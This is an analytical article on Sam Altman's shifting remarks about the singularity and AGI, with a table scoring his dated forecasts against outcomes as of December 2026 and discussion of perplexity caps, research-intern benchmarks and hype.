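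In 2017 Altman had said that the process probably could not be stopped, and now he was asking companies to hold part of it back. This was a limited reversal, because he had already wanted worldwide coordination then. He said that the cap need not be "a forever limit", since people would get smarter, and the merge returned as one possible way for that to happen. In Phoenix's (凤凰网) other translation, *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), he suggests that this could happen because machines explain things better, or through biological discoveries and neural interfaces.

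### Whether "past", "in" and "on the eve" can all be true

If the singularity is a single event, people cannot be in it in July and on the eve of it in December. The June 2025 statement is easier to reconcile with the latest one. A traveller falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon before reaching the singularity, so humanity could be past the event horizon and still on the eve of the singularity. But Altman now wants limits, and if companies can decline to push the button, "no return" must mean something modest, for instance that people will not give up the AI they already have.

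The July remark fits too if "singularity" has two senses. "In the singularity" could refer to a period of rapid change already under way, and "on the eve" to a later event within that period, such as the start of full self-improvement. Altman's words offer some support for this reading, since in 2025 he described a singularity that comes bit by bit and in 2026 he spoke of a button. But in July he also said "This is the moment", which is an odd way to describe a long period.

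He may instead have changed his mind. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of his August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, reports that Altman admitted overestimating how fast AI would change the world. After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, he had expected a rapid upheaval in the software industry, but he had underestimated the inertia of companies and of people's habits. He himself still copied and pasted by hand, although he had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to do such work. This would be a reason to retreat from "in" if the singularity meant a transformed society. By December, however, he was talking about how quickly the models had improved and how little he trusted his intuitions about them. That evidence would normally lead someone to place humanity further along, but Altman moved it back.

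Loose speech better explains the shift from July to December. Both remarks came in conversation, the first softened by "like" and the second borrowed from "the SF crowd". In the December interview he also asked, "How are we supposed to live through the singularity?" In one of Phoenix's translations, he then says the strangest part of living through it so far is how odd time now feels. The other translation has "this upheaval" instead of the singularity there, so the exact wording is uncertain, but he seems to have placed humanity both before the singularity and inside it within the same hour. His choice of "in" or "on the eve" is therefore weak evidence of how far AI has come. His more specific statements, that AI speeds up AI research and that full self-improvement has not begun, are better evidence.

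### Perplexity as a measure of progress

Altman said in December that OpenAI had begun to publish its models' perplexity so that people could see how quickly the models were getting smarter. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If it gives probability p to the piece that comes next, its loss on that piece is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely pieces. At a probability of 1/2, its perplexity would be 2.

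Altman also wanted to use the measure to set a limit. In Phoenix's translation, he said OpenAI had proposed a "perplexity cap", tied to safety evaluations and to the gap between human and machine intelligence, and was discussing it with other laboratories. Since better models have lower perplexity, the cap would presumably set a minimum perplexity. He did not think the cap would be enough, because even human-level AI could cause serious accidents.

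If perplexity began to fall faster, that would be better evidence of acceleration than anyone's impression, because researchers could compare how fast it fell in different periods. It would not by itself establish a takeoff, because a lower perplexity does not translate directly into a given gain in ability. The improvement could also come from better methods that people devised, and a burst of such improvements could soon run out. In a takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement, AI would have to produce much of the gain, and each gain would have to help produce the next.

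## Altman's dated claims about AGI and superintelligence, and how they came out

Altman has also attached years to some of his claims, so readers can check them against events. The table lists the main ones in the order he made them, with outcomes as of early December 2026. Where he named only a year, the deadline is the end of that year.

| Date said | Claim | Deadline | How firmly put | Outcome |
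|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's early years | OpenAI will build AGI | 2025 | A guess, later "totally random" | Missed |
| 23 September 2024 | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | March 2030 (2,000 days) to December 2032 (3,000 days) | "It is possible"; "it may take longer" | Open |
| November 2024 | "AGI", when asked what excited him about 2025 | 2025, if this was a forecast | Unclear | Missed, if this was a forecast |
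| 5 January 2025 | AGI during Donald Trump's term | 20 January 2029 | "Probably" | Open |
| 5 January 2025 | AI agents join the workforce and change what companies produce | 2025 | "May" | Partly right, but early |
| 10 June 2025 | Systems that can work out novel insights | 2026 | "Will likely" | Right |
| 10 June 2025 | Robots that can do tasks in the real world | 2027 | "May" | Open |
| September 2025 | Models that do things people cannot | 2030 | "Very surprised" if not | Arguably right already |
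| September 2025 | Scientific discoveries that people could not make alone | About September 2027 | "Very plausible" | Open |
| October 2025 | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Company goal | Met, in OpenAI's judgement |
| October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company goal | Open |
| Early 2026 | More intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | 2028 | "Could" | Open |
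| August 2026 | A system inside OpenAI that he would call AGI | 2026 | Firm | Open, with under four weeks left |
| 1 December 2026 | AI progress keeps accelerating | 2027 | Firm | Open |

### AGI in 2025

Altman's oldest date for AGI was 2025, ten years after OpenAI's founding. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg Opinion writes in *Be Wary Of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* (NDTV, 2025) that he admitted in the January 2025 Bloomberg interview that he had picked the date at random. He missed it. In August 2026 he told TIME that OpenAI was "not quite yet" at AGI, in a passage that Lockwood quotes in online notes on superintelligence.

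His answer to Garry Tan in November 2024 is harder to score, because he could have been excited about working on AGI in 2025 without expecting to finish it that year. In the same interview Altman said of AGI, "We basically know what to go do", which concerns the method and gives no date. He repeated that claim in "Reflections" two months later, so it is probably what he meant in his answer to Tan.

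### Agents in the workforce

By June 2025, Altman considered half of his forecast about agents to have come true. He wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" that agents that could do "real cognitive work" had arrived that year, and gave programming as his example.

Outside programming, AI agents in 2025 still did most paid work poorly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, far too few to replace a freelancer. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. An agent with Fable 5.2's success rate can do a good deal of paid work.

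The evidence also suggests that companies' output did not change materially in 2025. McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, a survey of about 2,000 people in companies and other organisations, found that 23% worked for organisations that were scaling up their use of AI agents. Only 39% reported that AI had any effect on their organisation's overall profits, and most of those attributed less than 5% of profits to it. McKinsey carried out the survey in the summer, so it missed the last months of the year, but a material change in output would probably have shown up in most firms by then. Altman conceded much the same in August 2026, when he said he had underestimated companies' inertia. He correctly predicted that agents were coming, but expected them to be useful roughly a year too early.

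### Novel insights and robots

OpenAI met the forecast for 2026 in May of that year. One of its internal models disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that this number grew only barely faster than n. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the disproof. The result is a novel insight by any ordinary standard, because specialists had failed to settle the question for eighty years.

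The forecast was less daring than this success makes it look. A month before Altman published it, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an AI system that found a faster way to multiply certain small matrices. A strict reader could therefore say that systems of the kind he forecast for 2026 already existed in 2025. The problems solved in 2026 were more important, but Altman had not said how important they would be.

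His forecast for 2027 has a similar weakness. Robots already weld cars and vacuum floors, so "robots that can do tasks in the real world" must mean something more general, but he did not say how general. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, 龙's Chinese account of a podcast interview, reports that in July 2026 Altman expected robots to have their "ChatGPT moment", a sudden move into everyday use, in two or three years. That puts mass use in 2028 or 2029, though capable robots could still appear in 2027.

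### The research intern

TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* describes two goals Altman announced in an October 2025 livestream: models that work like research interns within a year, and fully independent AI researchers by 2028. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* gives the months as September 2026 and March 2028. These are the most precise dates he has offered, and they are directly relevant to recursive self-improvement.

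OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached the first goal. Altman said at the company's developer conference on 29 September, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). OpenAI both set the goal and judged the result, and it had not published a pass mark in advance.

OpenAI later published figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). It estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

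These figures fit the word "intern" fairly well, since human interns also need help with much of their work. But an intern usually works on a project for weeks. If a two-day project consisted of four independent tasks of this size, and the agent had a 46% chance of completing each one, it would finish the project unaided less than 5% of the time. The March and October figures are also hard to compare, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The success rate would have risen even with no improvement in the models if researchers learned over the summer what the agents were good at. If they instead handed over harder work, the models improved more than the doubling suggests.

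To meet the goal for March 2028, an automated researcher would have to choose its own questions and notice when an approach has failed, over months rather than hours. OpenAI's percentages for half-day tasks do not measure either ability.

### Superintelligence around 2030

Altman's best-known date comes from *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of 23 September 2024. Altman (2024) argued that deep learning gets predictably better with more resources, that this had brought humanity to the threshold of superintelligence, and that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". The headline of Morris (2024), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, left out most of his caution. Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think* quotes the full sentence, which calls this "possible" and adds that "it may take longer".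 The vague "a few" also leaves the date open, since two or three thousand days would end between March 2030 and December 2032, but 5,000 would end in June 2038.

A year later, Altman made a weaker prediction but sounded more confident in it. He told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, overstates this, because a model can do some things that people cannot and still fail at much that they find easy, as Altman acknowledged in the interview. The Erdős disproof arguably fulfilled the prediction as he worded it, more than three years early.

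In the same interview he came closest to giving a test for superintelligence. He said that in "another couple of years" AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. The test is hard to apply. Mathematicians had not disproved Erdős's conjecture, but nobody can show that they never would have, and they could follow the argument once they had it.

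On 1 December 2026, Altman said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Taken literally, this means the next models would be smarter than any human. That would move superintelligence from the 2030s to the next release or two, unless "smartest" covers only some kinds of thinking.

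### Whether OpenAI already has AGI

In 2026 Altman came close several times to saying that OpenAI had built AGI. Early in the year he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", as The Verge noted in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. He added that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", but no big one. That fits poorly with his claim in "Reflections", a year earlier, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, since someone who still needs many breakthroughs knows at most which direction to take.

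In July he said that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 was near the threshold. In August he said "not quite yet" and predicted that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. In the same TIME interview, the company's research chief, Mark Chen, estimated that it was "80% of the way". Outsiders will have trouble checking Altman's forecast, because the system would be inside the company and the test is whether he would call it AGI.

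OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and declared the beginning of the "AGI era", according to *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (International Business Times, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further than Altman and said that in his personal view the company had built AGI. *L'intelligence de ChatGPT franchit un seuil historique* (Rakt, 2026) also reports OpenAI's claim that the model can automate everything a person can do on a computer. The model's score on the Remote Labor Index, which consists entirely of remote work projects, contradicts that claim.

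Whether Brockman was right depends on the definition. OpenAI's traditional definition requires an AI to do most economically valuable work. In late 2026 even the best agent scored below half on the Remote Labor Index, which excludes physical work, so on this evidence nobody had AGI. Altman used a looser test in the Bloomberg interview. Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, quotes him as saying that many people would call an AI "AGI-ish" if a company could hire it as a remote employee and get a great software engineer. Some people would say that the models of late 2026 pass, but OpenAI's success rate of 25% on one kind of programming suggests that "great" is still too strong.

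Altman himself told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", and in 2025 he also called it "not a super-useful term". OpenAI had drawn up five levels of AI, from chatbots to systems that can do the work of a whole organisation, to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI. But Altman said that for each level, one could find people who would call it AGI, as quoted in PYMNTS' *Sam Altman: OpenAI’s New Model Passes AGI Threshold* (2025).

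The meaning of AGI has also shifted in a way that makes his forecasts easier to meet. In December 2024 he predicted that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less", with a long stretch between it and superintelligence, as Heath reported in The Verge. A month later another Verge story, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’*, pointed out that what he now called superintelligence sounded much like OpenAI's old description of AGI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". If he now uses "superintelligence" for what OpenAI used to call AGI, then "AGI during Trump's term" is a weaker claim than it would have been in 2023.

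His hedges also make the forecasts hard to score. Forecasters often score a prediction by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If there is no AGI by January 2029, Altman scores 0.36 if "probably" means 60% and 0.81 if it means 90%. "May" is compatible with almost any probability, so nobody can score his forecasts about agents and robots with much precision.

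### The charge of hype, and Todd's scoring

Olson complained that Altman moves between humility and hype. She argued that admitting his earlier date was random made the new one sound more credible than it was. She also thought his message, that AGI will come soon and life will go on, suited politicians who wanted little regulation.

Others pointed to OpenAI's need for money. TechSpot noted that "a few thousand days" appeared while OpenAI was trying to raise between $6 billion and $6.5 billion. Futurism observed that Altman's confidence about AGI perfectly suited a business that needed ever more capital and computing power. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also gave it an interest in what counted as AGI. TIME reported in January 2025 that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI achieved AGI, reportedly defined as a system able to earn $100 billion in profits, and that OpenAI's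 board had discretion to decide whether this had happened.

The motive is real, but it does not show that the forecasts were wrong. Altman also did not always say what would have helped him most. On 20 January 2025 he denied having built AGI, and his dates have tended to be later than his rivals'. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had both said that AI could outsmart people by 2026.

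The best test of the charge is the writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), which scored 18 months of AI forecasts. He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic and that almost everyone else had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, missed by the most, along with the general public. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd himself was more bullish than most, but he had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

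Todd's result is about leaders as a group and questions with clear answers, so it can't show that Altman is right about AGI. It fits his record on the dates that have passed, though: he expected agents too soon and was right about novel insights. Someone who dismissed everything he said as salesmanship would have made worse predictions for 2026 than someone who believed most of it and added some delay.

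OpenAI's plans were more cautious than its public statements. 龙 reports Altman's account that in early 2025 the company feared its revenue would not keep up with the computing power it was buying. It expanded into consumer apps and media partly to have another use for the chips. OpenAI was preparing for slower growth in the months around "Reflections", while Altman wrote confidently about AGI. That supports Olson's suspicion that he sounded surer than he was. The caution turned out to be mistaken, because revenue grew faster than anyone had expected, and Altman now finds it absurd.

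### Why the six-word post has no score

"Near the singularity; unclear which side" can't be scored this way, because it gives neither a date nor a way to tell whether the event has happened. Kurzweil used "near" for a span of forty years, and by that usage the post wouldn't be wrong even if nothing happened until the 2040s. Altman also didn't say which meaning of "the singularity" he had in mind, so there is no agreed event to check for.

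The second half of the line, "unclear which side", removes the remaining risk of being wrong, because it also covers the case in which the singularity has already happened. The post therefore makes no claim definite enough to check later. Altman's prediction that AGI would come in Trump's term can be judged when the term ends on 20 January 2029, although people will argue mainly about what AGI means.
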